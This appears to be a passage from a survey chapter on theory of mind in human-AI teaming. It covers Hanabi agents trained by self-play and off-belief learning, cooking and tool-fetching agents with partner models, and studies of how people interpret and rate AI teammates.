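Even with approximation, belief updates take much longer at higher levels. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014; first published in 2009) replaces the full set of possibilities with random samples. With 1,000 samples per level, one belief update in the two-player tiger game took 0.33 seconds at level 1 and 11 minutes 41 seconds at level 2, about 2,100 times as long. These times were measured on a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4 and would be much shorter today, but faster hardware does not remove the exponential growth. Much of the time went to working out the other player's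 best action, which the program had to do in order to predict it.

The learner built by Callaghan and colleagues tracks the teacher's beliefs but skips the most computationally demanding step, which is choosing each statement for its effect on the rest of the lesson. It scores statements one at a time, using its current estimate of what the teacher thinks. This simplification is sensible when there are only 24 rules and a few kinds of teacher, and when a poor statement wastes one card. But the learner cannot plan ahead, for instance by saving a confusing remark until the teacher has settled an easier point. Callaghan and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required by the interactive POMDP remains an obstacle to more complex tasks and richer models of people.

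The right depth also depends on how people reason. *Logic in the Lab* (Verbrugge, 2013) cites studies in which both children and adults had trouble with second-order reasoning in games. In Verbrugge's own laboratory, people made the best decision in more than 90% of game items when they had step-by-step training, a clear display and prompts to consider what their opponent would do. Even then, eye-tracking indicated that most of them reasoned forwards as far as they could instead of working backwards from the end of the game, as game theory recommends.

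A learner gains little from modelling a teacher who reasons flawlessly through many levels, since few such teachers exist. Brooks and Szafir cite simulations of competitive games in which second-order reasoning helped somewhat and deeper levels helped progressively less. Teaching is cooperative, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it gives no reason to expect much benefit from a third level.

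Modelling the shortcuts people actually take may matter more than adding levels of reasoning. In the editors' note to *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) observe that engineers tend to treat human bias as an error to correct, although it also saves people time and effort in predicting others. The card-sorting learner tries to correct the effects of bias, but it also relies on bias being systematic. It can anticipate the mistakes of a teacher who neglects squiggles, but a teacher who played cards at random would be much harder to help.

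Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, report that people interpret robots partly by attributing second-order beliefs to them, and warn that reinforcement learning models may be unable to deal with mistakes in these attributions. A learner that says "It seems like you want me to know" invites this kind of attribution. The teacher may assume that the learner has understood the whole plan of the lesson, and leave out cards that it still needs. The learner would need a third-order model to detect that mistake. This is one reason to consider such a model, but it would be easier to have the learner say which rules it still considers possible.

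## Hanabi: signals that human partners cannot interpret

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players communicate through hints. The rules limit what a hint can contain and how many hints players can give, so good players choose hints that imply more than they state. Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves do this so well that they reach nearly perfect scores, but their hints often make no sense to people.

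### Why a hint has to imply more than it states

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds a pile in each colour, in order from 1 to 5, so the highest score is 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. Discarding a card or playing a 5 returns a token. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and losing all three usually makes the score zero.

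Telling a partner both the colour and the number of a card usually takes two hints. In a two-player game, a perfect score requires the team to play 25 cards, and the deck runs out after at most 17 discards and 29 hints. One hint can cover several cards, but players who wait for full information about every card will struggle to finish.

Suppose the green 1 is on the table, and Ben points to one card in Ana's hand and says "green". Ana could interpret this in several ways:

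| What Ana takes the hint to mean | What she does |
|---|---|
| This card is green | Keeps it until she learns its number |
| This card is green and you can play it | Plays it |
| Play your leftmost card | Plays a card Ben may not have pointed to |
| Discard your fifth card | Throws away a card Ben may want her to keep |

A newcomer would probably choose the first or second interpretation. The third resembles an example in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), where a trained partner takes "blue" as an instruction to play the leftmost card. Some trained agents give colour hints the fourth meaning, according to *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021).

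If Ana can't see any other green cards, hers could be any of the nine that remain, and only the two green 2s are playable. Her card has a 22% chance of being playable if she takes the hint literally, but a 100% chance if she knows that Ben gives colour hints only for playable cards.

Now suppose she thinks it equally likely that Ben follows this convention or hints literally. If he follows it, he gives this hint with probability 0.6 when the card is playable and never otherwise. If he hints literally, he gives it with probability 0.2 in either case. With these invented numbers, the chance that the card is playable is

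$$\frac{\frac{2}{9}\times 0.4}{\frac{2}{9}\times 0.4+\frac{7}{9}\times 0.1}\approx 0.53$$

That is not worth the risk when the players lose a life for a mistake. Ben's hint is useful only if he can predict what Ana will think he intends, which is a second-order inference.

People can misunderstand each other's clues too. Board Game Arena, a website where people play Hanabi, warns that games go badly when teammates interpret clues very differently, and lets whoever sets up a table display the conventions to use.

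### How self-play produces private conventions

In *self-play*, an agent trains with copies of itself. Suppose that early in training, one copy happens to play its leftmost card after the hint "blue", and the play succeeds. That copy becomes slightly more likely to respond to "blue" this way, so the other copy now does better by saying "blue" when the leftmost card is playable. Each change reinforces the other until "blue" reliably means "play your leftmost card". In another training run, chance might give "blue" a different meaning.

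*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simpler game. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game, which earns 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns half a point.

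Self-play agents learned to use the light and earned the full 10 points. But "on" meant dog in some training runs and cat in others. When the researchers paired agents from ten runs, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest scored −10 because their agents had learned opposite codes.

Hanabi allows many more codes. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, reported that when learning agents from separate training runs played together, they scored only slightly above zero.

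Other-Play, a 2020 method, uses the game's symmetries to prevent some of these codes. For example, the colours are interchangeable, so an agent can't settle on a code that treats blue differently from red. But other arbitrary choices remain, such as whether to signal "play this" with a colour or a number. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Other-Play agents usually used numbers. They averaged 4.05 points when paired with a bot that had learned to use colours.

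### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning stops arbitrary codes from forming by fixing in advance how an agent interprets its partner's earlier moves. During training, the agent interprets them as if they came from a fixed policy, $\pi_0$, such as choosing moves at random. It plans future moves on the assumption that both players will follow the policy it is learning, $\pi_1$. Hu and colleagues define the value of a position to a player as an average over every history that fits what the player knows:

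$$V(h) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid h, \pi_0)\; V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$$

Here $h$ is everything the player has seen and done, and $\tau$ is a full history of the game, including hidden cards. $P(\tau \mid h, \pi_0)$ is the probability of that history if $\pi_0$ had chosen the earlier moves, and $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the expected score if both players follow $\pi_1$ from then on.

For Hanabi, training works like this:

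1. A network learns to predict a player's hidden hand from games in which $\pi_0$ chooses the moves.
2. When the agent considers a move in training, the program draws a possible hand from this network's predictions.
3. The program simulates the move and the partner's reply from that imagined position, using the current version of $\pi_1$.
4. The agent updates its estimate of the move's value from the simulated result.
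5. To add a level of inference, the researchers repeat the procedure with the finished policy as the new $\pi_0$.

A random partner would be about equally likely to say "green" whether or not Ana's card was playable. At level 1, Ana therefore learns from the hint only that the card is green, and the chance that it is playable stays at 22%. A code like "blue means leftmost" can't develop, because the agent treats "blue" as a random choice no matter how often its partner uses it.

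The agent nevertheless learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts. In the pet game, it spends points to remove the barrier and scores 5 with any partner trained the same way. An older method teaches the agent the best response to a partner who *keeps* moving at random. That agent ends the game for 1 point, since showing the pet to someone who will guess at random would waste points.

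At level 2, the agent interprets hints as coming from a level-1 partner, who tends to share useful facts. Suppose such a partner would say "green" with probability 0.3 if the card was playable and 0.1 if it wasn't. Hearing "green" then raises the chance that the card is playable to 46%. If a level-2 partner would say it with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, a level-3 agent would put the chance at 74%. These numbers are invented, but they show how "green" can come to mean "probably playable" without an arbitrary choice. Hu and colleagues proved that the method has only one solution for a given $\pi_0$ and a fixed amount of randomness in the choice of moves. Separate training runs should therefore arrive at the same policy, apart from training errors.

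They tested the agents in two-player games with three kinds of partner: a copy, an agent from another run of the same method, and Clone Bot, a network that imitates recorded human games:

| Agent | With a copy | With another training run | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
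| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level-1 agent averaged almost 21 points by relying on literal information, and it knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards it played. Adding three more levels raised the average by about three points, both when the agent played with a copy of itself and when it played with Clone Bot.

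Higher levels of off-belief learning don't help with every partner, however. With a bot that signals through colours, scores rose from 13.21 at level 1 to 21.78 at level 4, but with a bot that signals through numbers, they peaked at 15.99 at level 2 and fell to 14.46 at level 4. The method makes agents trained with it compatible with each other, but a partner with different habits can still mislead an agent that infers too much.

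### Giving the agent a model of its partner's beliefs

*Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues, 2019) gave an agent estimates of what each player believed. One version received only the probabilities of its own cards, given the hints and the visible cards. Another also received an estimate of what its partner believed about the partner's own hand. To make that estimate, the agent had to guess its own hand first, because its partner could see those cards and rule them out. It used the single most likely hand, since averaging over a few samples gave unreliable estimates. Both versions also earned a bonus for hints that brought the partner's estimated beliefs closer to the partner's actual hand.

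In two-player games, the standard agent averaged 20.64 points, the version with only its own card probabilities 21.55, and the version with nested beliefs 21.43. With five players, the averages were 15.26, 18.87 and 18.49. The nested beliefs clearly helped only in four-player games, where they raised the average from 17.40 to 19.13. Without the bonus for informative hints, agents with nested beliefs did no better than the standard agent. Scores also fell sharply when the bonus was large. Fuchs and colleagues suspect that the agents then used up their tokens describing each other's hands instead of building the piles.

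All of these scores come from self-play, so they don't show whether a person could understand the hints. There is good reason to doubt that a person could, because two copies of an agent can learn conventions that give a hint extra meaning. Hu and colleagues point out that giving the agent the literal card probabilities doesn't prevent this. Fuchs and colleagues' agent models what its partner knows about the cards, which is a first-order inference, but it doesn't separately estimate what a stranger would think a hint was for.

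### What people take an agent's hints to mean

Other researchers designed agents around the way people talk. *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, 2017) bases its agent on Grice's maxims, particularly relevance and clarity. The agent first chooses an action for the person to take, then looks for a hint that will suggest it. In 1,211 games with 224 people, the agent scored significantly higher than the baseline agents.

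Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, used recordings from this project to test whether hints conveyed more than their literal content. For each play, they calculated the probability that the card would fail, given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. The *convention gap* is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. They proved that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the record of the game, and the partner's choice of hint conveys nothing beyond its literal content.

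The recordings included three agents. Intentional chooses its hints in the way just described. Full also interprets the person's hints as signals to play or discard. Outer gives informative hints without reasoning about intent. For comparison, the researchers analysed games between people and games between copies of off-belief agents:

| Who played the card | Partner | Failures predicted from literal information | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points |
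|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People | Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| People | Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| People | Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | A copy | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Off-belief, level 5 | A copy | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |

People took similar risks with all three agents, judging by the literal information, but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand, but only 44% of the cards it pointed to were playable, compared with 57% for Full and 59% for Intentional. When people played a card right after a hint, they failed 31% of the time with Outer and about 8% of the time with the other two.

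The likely explanation is that people took "this is green" to mean "play this", as they would with a human partner. Fukushima and colleagues don't claim this, because the gap doesn't show how a player reasoned; a partner who simply tends to point out playable cards also produces a gap. Two of the 228 participants made more than half of the plays with agents, but the difference between Full and Outer also appeared when the researchers compared the same people's games with both.

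People probably applied their own conventions to agents that had none. When people played cards that no hint had pointed to, the plays failed 22% of the time with human partners, compared with the 69% predicted from literal information. With agents, they failed 84% of the time, compared with a predicted 72%. One convention on Board Game Arena is that a hint to play a card can also cover the newest unmarked card in another player's hand. Someone who assumes that an agent follows such a convention will play cards that the agent's hints did not recommend.

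Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI Teams*, tested another agent that accounts for implied meaning. Fukushima and colleagues report that the study collected 246 completed surveys. Of the people paired with this agent, 41% thought their teammate was human, compared with 24% of those paired with an agent that chose hints to reduce uncertainty. According to Siu and colleagues, this difference was the only significant survey result, and the agent averaged about 15 points with people. The study therefore shows that accounting for implied meaning made the agent seem more human, but it is weak evidence that people preferred the agent as a partner.

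### Scores and preferences

In a 2021 study, Siu and colleagues asked 29 people to play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, which follows rules written by a programmer and uses common human conventions. Participants didn't know which agent was which. Average scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it understood them better.

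The 19 experienced players rated the Other-Play agent especially badly, while the 10 novices rated the two agents about the same. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Experienced players have stronger expectations about what a hint means, so they may be quicker to notice when a partner ignores them. With so few participants, the study could have missed a real difference in scores, but the difference in preference was large.

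In a later study, however, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played with two of eight agents, four games with each. Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, so people don't object to learned partners in general. These ratings are also better evidence for off-belief learning than its scores with Clone Bot, because they come from people.

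The paper reports comparable ratings for SmartBot and Other-Play and presents this as support for the earlier study, but that study found a clear preference for SmartBot. The mix of participants may explain the difference. Most of the 241 participants came from a general subject pool, which probably included fewer experienced players than the 2021 sample.

People's scores with an agent correlated only weakly with how they rated it (0.35, or 0.20 without an agent that moved at random). They gave lower ratings to agents that more often discarded cards they knew to be playable. Siu and colleagues calculate that a one-percentage-point rise in such discards would lower an agent's rating by 9 points out of 35. That figure is an extrapolation, because every agent except the random one did this at most 0.5% of the time. Still, people's clicks on a button for marking questionable moves suggested a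 similar problem. Of the clicks that followed a card the agent played, 43% were for cards it already knew to be unplayable.

### Learning conventions from human games

An agent can learn the conventions people use instead of avoiding conventions. The obvious method is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a network on recorded games to predict the move a person would make. It works badly on its own because one odd move can lead to a position unlike any in those games, where the network has little data on which to base its prediction.

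Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, dealt with this problem when they built artificial players to stand in for people in tests. They trained networks on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, then improved them through self-play. To keep the play human, they added a penalty for departing from the original clone:

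$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{proxy}}\right)$$

The last term measures how far the new policy's move probabilities are from the clone's, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The finished *human proxies* for two-player games chose the same move as the human player 63% of the time, and the human move was among their top four 95% of the time. In self-play, they lost all three lives in at most 0.1% of games, compared with 11% to 18% for the clones.

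The researchers keep the proxies and most of the games private, and release 3,079 games for others to learn from. These are some of the first two-player results with the proxies:

| Agent | Human games available for training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to a clone, full data | About 101,000 | 22.59 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | None | 21.04 |
| Best response to a clone, released data | 1,858 | 19.41 |
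| Other-Play | None | 13.91 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Clone, released data | 1,858 | 2.12 |

A *best response* learns to play as well as it can with a partner that behaves like the clone. It did better than off-belief learning when trained with the full data, but worse with only the released games. The full-data score may also be inflated, because the proxies learned from the same collection of games. Among the agents limited to the released data or to none, the clone was the best at predicting people's moves but the worst partner, so predicting moves well is evidently not enough to play well with people.

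These scores measure how well an agent fits one community, the players on hanab.live, who share a published set of conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the proxies with people.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested how well agents that had learned from human data played with real people. Two of the agents outperformed human experts when playing with a varied group of strangers. The experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours, did better when their partner was another expert. The groups were small, so this pattern is uncertain, but it would make sense if experts share conventions that the agents had only partly learned.

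Language models can learn about conventions from text. Dizdarević and colleagues described the state of the game in words to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and asked it to choose moves. With the two-player proxies, it averaged 5.43 points, and 9.91 when the prompt also described the community's conventions. Its median score was zero either way, so it lost all three lives in at least half the games. In three-player games, it averaged 14.38 without the conventions and 14.62 with them, more than any other agent limited to the released data. However, the researchers had no off-belief agent to compare it with in those games, and they ran only 100 games for the model instead of the usual 1,000.

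Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) have since tested 17 newer language models in games with two to five players, in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*. They compared three kinds of prompt, the simplest of which gave only explicit card details. They also trained a small open model on Hanabi data, which brought its scores close to those of strong proprietary reasoning models and above those of the best models without extended reasoning. This suggests that a model doesn't have to be large to play well, but researchers would still have to test whether people can interpret its hints.

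### What each remedy costs

An agent that avoids conventions scores lower when its partner could have understood them. When each agent played with a copy of itself, the level-1 off-belief agent averaged about three points less than the level-4 agent. It would also miss much of what an experienced human partner tried to tell it, since people who regularly play together play cards that look risky on literal information alone. Higher levels recover the points, but only by adding inferences that some partners don't share. The method needs no human games, but each new level requires another round of training.

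Learning people's conventions requires a large record of how they behave. Hanabi has more than 100,000 recorded games from one community, but few workplaces have anything similar for their robots. Recordings can also be biased. *The Hanabi Challenge* notes that players often abandon games once they can no longer get a perfect score. An agent trained on one group's games may also misinterpret people from another group, and its mistakes could be harder to spot because its hints look familiar.

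Off-belief learning seems the better starting point for an agent that will work with strangers. It did better than the method that learned from fewer than 2,000 human games, and people rated it well. Learning from recordings is more attractive when there are many recordings of the people the agent will work with. This choice matters less for legible movements, because observers can interpret them by assuming only that the agent moves efficiently, but a Hanabi hint has no physical path to exaggerate.

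People can also tell an agent which convention to use. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) includes an instruction to play the cards whose colour a partner has named, and otherwise to hint colours to the partner. Writing an instruction takes much less work than collecting thousands of games, and human players also display their conventions at online tables. However, someone has to put the convention into words, and a short instruction won't cover every situation.

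None of these remedies guarantees that an agent will adjust to the particular person it is playing with. Hu and colleagues observe that people adapt to each other and introduce new conventions during a game, which off-belief learning doesn't capture. In the 2021 study, teams scored significantly higher in the second set of three games than in the first, even though each person had switched to a different agent. Siu and colleagues attribute the improvement to people changing how they played.

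## Shared tasks: whether theory of mind improves human-agent teams

When people played Hanabi with trained agents, they adapted to partners that did not adapt to them. An agent that also modelled the person and adjusted its own behaviour should be a better partner, and researchers have tested this by having people cook or fetch tools with such agents. People sometimes understood the agent better or felt better understood, but their teams' results improved little, if at all.

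### When each side models the other

Wang and Goel (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication*, use the term *mutual theory of mind* for a situation in which a person and an agent each interpret what is on the other's mind, and keep revising that interpretation in response to what the other says and does. These interpretations can be first-order or second-order. Wang and Goel describe the process in three stages:

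1. The agent interprets the person's goals, needs or preferences from their words and behaviour, and responds.
2. The person works out from the response how the agent has interpreted them.
3. The person reacts, and the agent revises its interpretation.

Suppose a person in a shared kitchen puts lettuce on a plate. The agent infers that the person will assemble the burgers, so it starts frying beef. The person realises what the agent expects but wanted to do the frying, so they take over the pan. The agent can then correct its mistake. The card-sorting learner has an equivalent of this third stage, but PublicSelf does not.

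Wang and Goel also studied whether an agent can estimate what people think of it. For ten weeks, a virtual teaching assistant answered questions in the forum of an online class with about 376 students. Every two weeks, the students rated how humanlike, intelligent and likeable it seemed. Ratings tended to be higher when the students' questions were easy to read, positive in tone and varied, and lower when they were wordy. An agent can therefore get some information about how people see it from the wording of their questions, but these associations don't show that using it would help the students.

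Ashktorab, Bouneffouf and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap*, set a stricter standard for mutual theory of mind. Each side must explicitly model the other, including how the other sees it, and each must be able to see and update the other's model. They argue that teams need these second-order models to get the full benefit, a prediction experiments can test.

### Cooking against the clock

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people make burgers with an agent in a difficult version of Overcooked, a video game about cooks who share a kitchen. Both cooks act at the same time, beef burns if nobody collects it, and orders expire. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024 that newer models have superseded.

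The agent had a theory-of-mind module, which inferred the person's intentions from their behaviour so that the agent could adjust its strategy. A separate module handled messages. The experiment had a *mixed design*, in which communication varied between four groups and each person played both with and without the theory-of-mind module. In one group, the person and the agent could message each other. In the second, only the person could send messages, in the third, only the agent could, and in the fourth, neither could. The researchers analysed the team scores and ratings of 68 people.

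The module made no significant difference to the score. With 68 people who each try both versions, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting an average difference a third as large as the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

With the module, people did feel that the agent understood them better (an effect size of 0.34) and that they understood the agent better (0.18). By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. In the group where only the person could send messages, average ratings were lower with the module than without it, so the benefit may depend on how the team communicates. The ratings also don't show that the module's inferences were correct, because people can feel understood by an agent that has misread them.

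The module raised the score from 115.5 to 136 when the agent's partner was a scripted program. This makes the lack of a clear benefit with people more puzzling.

### Why two-way messages may have hurt

Teams that could send messages in both directions had the lowest scores. The likely cause is time pressure, since most participants thought communicating added to their burden. A cook who is reading a message isn't watching the beef, and writing a reply takes even more time.

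As an invented example, suppose that reading and answering a message takes 5 seconds, and that one exchange in four prevents a mistake that would have wasted 15 seconds. The average exchange then saves 3.75 seconds but takes 5, so the team would do better without messages, even though some of them are useful. In a slower task, where the same mistake wasted a minute, the average exchange would save 15 seconds and be well worth the time.

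A language model also takes time to write, so its message may describe a kitchen that has already changed.

However, the evidence for a harmful effect is weaker than the evidence about the module. Each message group had only about 17 people, with different people in each, so a few unusually good or bad cooks could have affected the comparison. The result is a reason to keep messages short in fast tasks, but it provides little evidence about tasks in which people can stop and talk.

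### A faster agent

In *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, the same group (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then redesigned the agent to have a fast part and a slow part. The fast part keeps choosing actions while the language model is still working. It is a *finite-state machine*, a set of situations with rules for what to do in each and when to switch between them.

In the slow part, the language model periodically reads the history of the game and describes the person's habits and plans in ordinary language. The researchers write this step as

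$$b^n = \text{LLM}(\tau_{0:t_n},\, b^{n-1})$$

where $b^n$ is the new description, $\tau_{0:t_n}$ is everything the agent has perceived up to that time, and $b^{n-1}$ is the previous description. Unlike a Bayesian model, this step does not assign a probability to each possible intention. The language model uses the description to write guidelines for the agent, then writes code that changes the rules of the finite-state machine.

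The researchers recruited 71 students and obtained valid data from 68, of whom 36 played on one kitchen map and 32 on another. Each student played two games with each of four agents. A game lasted 500 quarter-second steps, or just over two minutes. The table compares the full agent with the version without the theory-of-mind module. For the rankings, an agent received four points for each first place and one for each last place.

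| Measure | With the module | Without the module |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, map 1 | 111.5 | 103.2 |
| Average score, map 2 | 160.6 | 152.0 |
| Preference points, map 1 | 101 | 91 |
| Preference points, map 2 | 89 | 95 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement in scores as significant, but chance could easily explain it, judging by the averages and their standard errors alone. The averages differ by only 8 or 9 points, and their standard errors are between 5 and 8. Each student played with both versions, which could make the comparison more precise, so a real benefit is possible. It would be modest, about 8% on the first map and 6% on the second.

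On the second map, students preferred the agent without the module and also rated it as more cooperative. That agent did slightly more of the work, 62% compared with 59%, and the researchers suggest that people may prefer partners who work more. This is plausible, though the difference is small. The result is also a reason not to treat preference as a measure of how well an agent understands someone.

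The researchers tested 17 language models and settings with scripted partners. The module raised the average score in ten cases and lowered it in seven. GPT-4o gained about 21 points, while o3-mini at high effort lost about 11. GPT-4o mini, the model in the 2024 experiment, gained only 3 points, from 50 to 53. The large gain with a scripted partner in the first experiment therefore did not carry over to the new agent and its new partners, each of which could do only one job.

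### Showing people what the agent thinks they want

An agent can model its partner without revealing what it has inferred. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, studied whether revealing it helps. In their game, the person plays a worker who walks to one of several numbered stations. The agent, called the fetcher, has to work out which station, collect the right tool and bring it there. The team's score depends on how many steps this takes, so the worker should choose a path that is both short and legible.

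The fetcher starts with a probability for each station. When the worker takes a step away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It commits to a station once the probability exceeds 0.95. If two stations are equally likely and the worker steps away from one of them, the probability of the other becomes

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5} \approx 0.952$$

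One clear step is therefore enough. While several stations remain equally likely, the fetcher makes any move that would help with all of them, or waits.

Amitai and colleagues recruited 313 people online and analysed the results of 279. One group could always see which stations the fetcher still considered possible, another could see this by clicking a button, and a third could not see it. Everyone played four scenarios of increasing difficulty, three times each. The fetcher inferred goals the same way in all three groups, so the experiment tested the value of showing people a partner model, rather than the value of having one, which the cooking experiments tested.

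The number of steps and the time people took were almost the same in all three groups ($p = 0.965$ and $p = 0.928$). Their ratings of mental workload and satisfaction did not differ significantly either. This null result is more convincing than the one from the first cooking experiment, because a study of this size would probably have detected an effect that accounted for as little as 3% of the variation in scores between people.

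The paper nevertheless concludes that sharing the agent's beliefs improved how people perceived the collaboration. It bases this on their answers to open questions, which ChatGPT-4o sorted into themes and the first author checked. Of the people who never saw the fetcher's beliefs, 36% expressed confusion about its behaviour. Of those who always saw them, 49% described deliberately trying to influence it, and one wrote of trying to "coax the fetcher" towards a toolbox. But 45% of those with the button complained that the fetcher was inefficient or unresponsive.

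These answers suggest that the display gave people a clearer idea of how the fetcher worked. They are weak evidence that people experienced better collaboration, because the satisfaction scores, which measured this more directly, did not differ significantly.

Amitai and colleagues suggest that the display may have cancelled out its own benefits by overloading people at critical moments. They acknowledge that the average workload ratings don't show this, but argue that such ratings could miss brief peaks. A simpler explanation is that people hardly needed the display. They could already work out much of what the fetcher had inferred by watching it set off or wait. A worker who knows the goal also has an obvious way to make it clear, by stepping away from the other stations. Forty per cent of the people without the display said they tried to signal their station early.

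The display could matter more if the agent's movements didn't reveal its beliefs, such as when it was working in another room. It might also help if people could correct a wrong guess directly, as Ashktorab and colleagues recommend. In this game, they could correct it only by moving.

### When partners can stop modelling each other

A team may also need less theory of mind as it gains experience and builds *common ground*, which is information that partners share and know they share. Drivers in the same country, for instance, keep to the same side of the road without thinking about each other's beliefs. They wonder what another driver is thinking only when a car comes towards them on the wrong side. A Hanabi convention works similarly for players who know it.

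In *Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction*, van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn simulated how partners could develop common ground. Their agents played The Game, a cooperative card game in which two players try to place 98 numbered cards on four shared piles. The cards usually go up in number on two piles and down on the other two. The players can't discuss their hands, and one player's card may leave the other with nowhere to play.

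Each agent had to play at least two cards per turn and could play more. It tracked how many cards its partner played and matched its own eagerness to that number. It also used the score to adjust how much weight it gave its own advantage. When its partner's behaviour and the score both stopped changing, the agent assumed the two players had reached common ground and stopped updating.

After enough practice, the agents played between 87 and 90 cards per game on average, and their scores stayed at that level after they stopped modelling each other. Collaborative play was statistically significantly better than purely self-interested play, but the reported test implies a difference of only about 2.6 cards.

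The shortcut can fail if one agent stops updating too early and settles on a strategy while its partner is still changing. Their strategies then no longer fit together, and play slowly becomes more self-interested, but this happens quickly if both agents wrongly believe they have common ground. Even a successful pair may miss a better strategy because neither agent is still looking for one. Partners therefore need a way to notice when an old routine no longer works.

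The scores rose while the agents were adjusting to each other, and common ground then preserved the gain, although Van der Meulen and colleagues present the result as evidence that agents with common ground perform better while having less need to model each other. The theory of mind in the simulation is also very simple, since the agents adjust numbers in response to each other's play and never represent what a partner believes. *Finding Common Ground* (Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) compares two models that start with demanding theory of mind reasoning and later switch to learned common ground. Neither model has been tested with a human partner, so it is unknown how quickly people would settle into a routine with an agent.

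If people do settle into routines quickly, a theory-of-mind module would help mainly in the first minutes or when something changes. Once two cooks have noticed that one fries and the other assembles, they don't have to infer each other's plans for every burger. Averaging the team's performance over a whole game would then hide most of the benefit. Researchers could test for it by changing the orders or the layout halfway through and measuring how long each team takes to recover.

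### The person's own theory of mind

The person in a team can also do most of the adapting. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) studied whether people who think about what an AI system knows benefit more from working with it. They analysed existing data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, two language models from 2024.

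Working alone, people answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by 16. People improved even on questions that the model could not solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

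To compare individuals, the researchers estimated one ability for working alone and another for working with AI:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \begin{cases} \text{logit}^{-1}(\theta_i - \beta_j) & \text{alone} \\ \text{logit}^{-1}(\kappa_i - \beta_j - \gamma_j) & \text{with AI} \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is person $i$'s ability alone and $\kappa_i$ is their ability with AI. The difficulty of question $j$ is $\beta_j$, and $\gamma_j$ is the change in difficulty when AI is available. The function $\text{logit}^{-1}$ turns the result into a probability, which is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.34, so the people who did best alone were often not the ones who did best with AI.

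Language models then rated each person's prompts for signs of theory of mind, such as tailoring a request to what the AI knows or can do. For example, a person might describe a diagram because the model can't see it. People with higher ratings tended to do better with AI than their ability when working alone predicted, with a correlation of 0.22. The relationship is real but weak, accounting for about 5% of the differences in rank.

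The claim that theory of mind doesn't predict solo performance is less certain. That association was also positive, and its 95% interval (−0.16 to 0.99 on the log-odds scale) is compatible with a substantial link. The estimated difference between the two associations was 0.65, with an interval that barely excluded zero (0.02 to 1.26). The difference was clearer, at 1.53, with a narrower definition of theory of mind.

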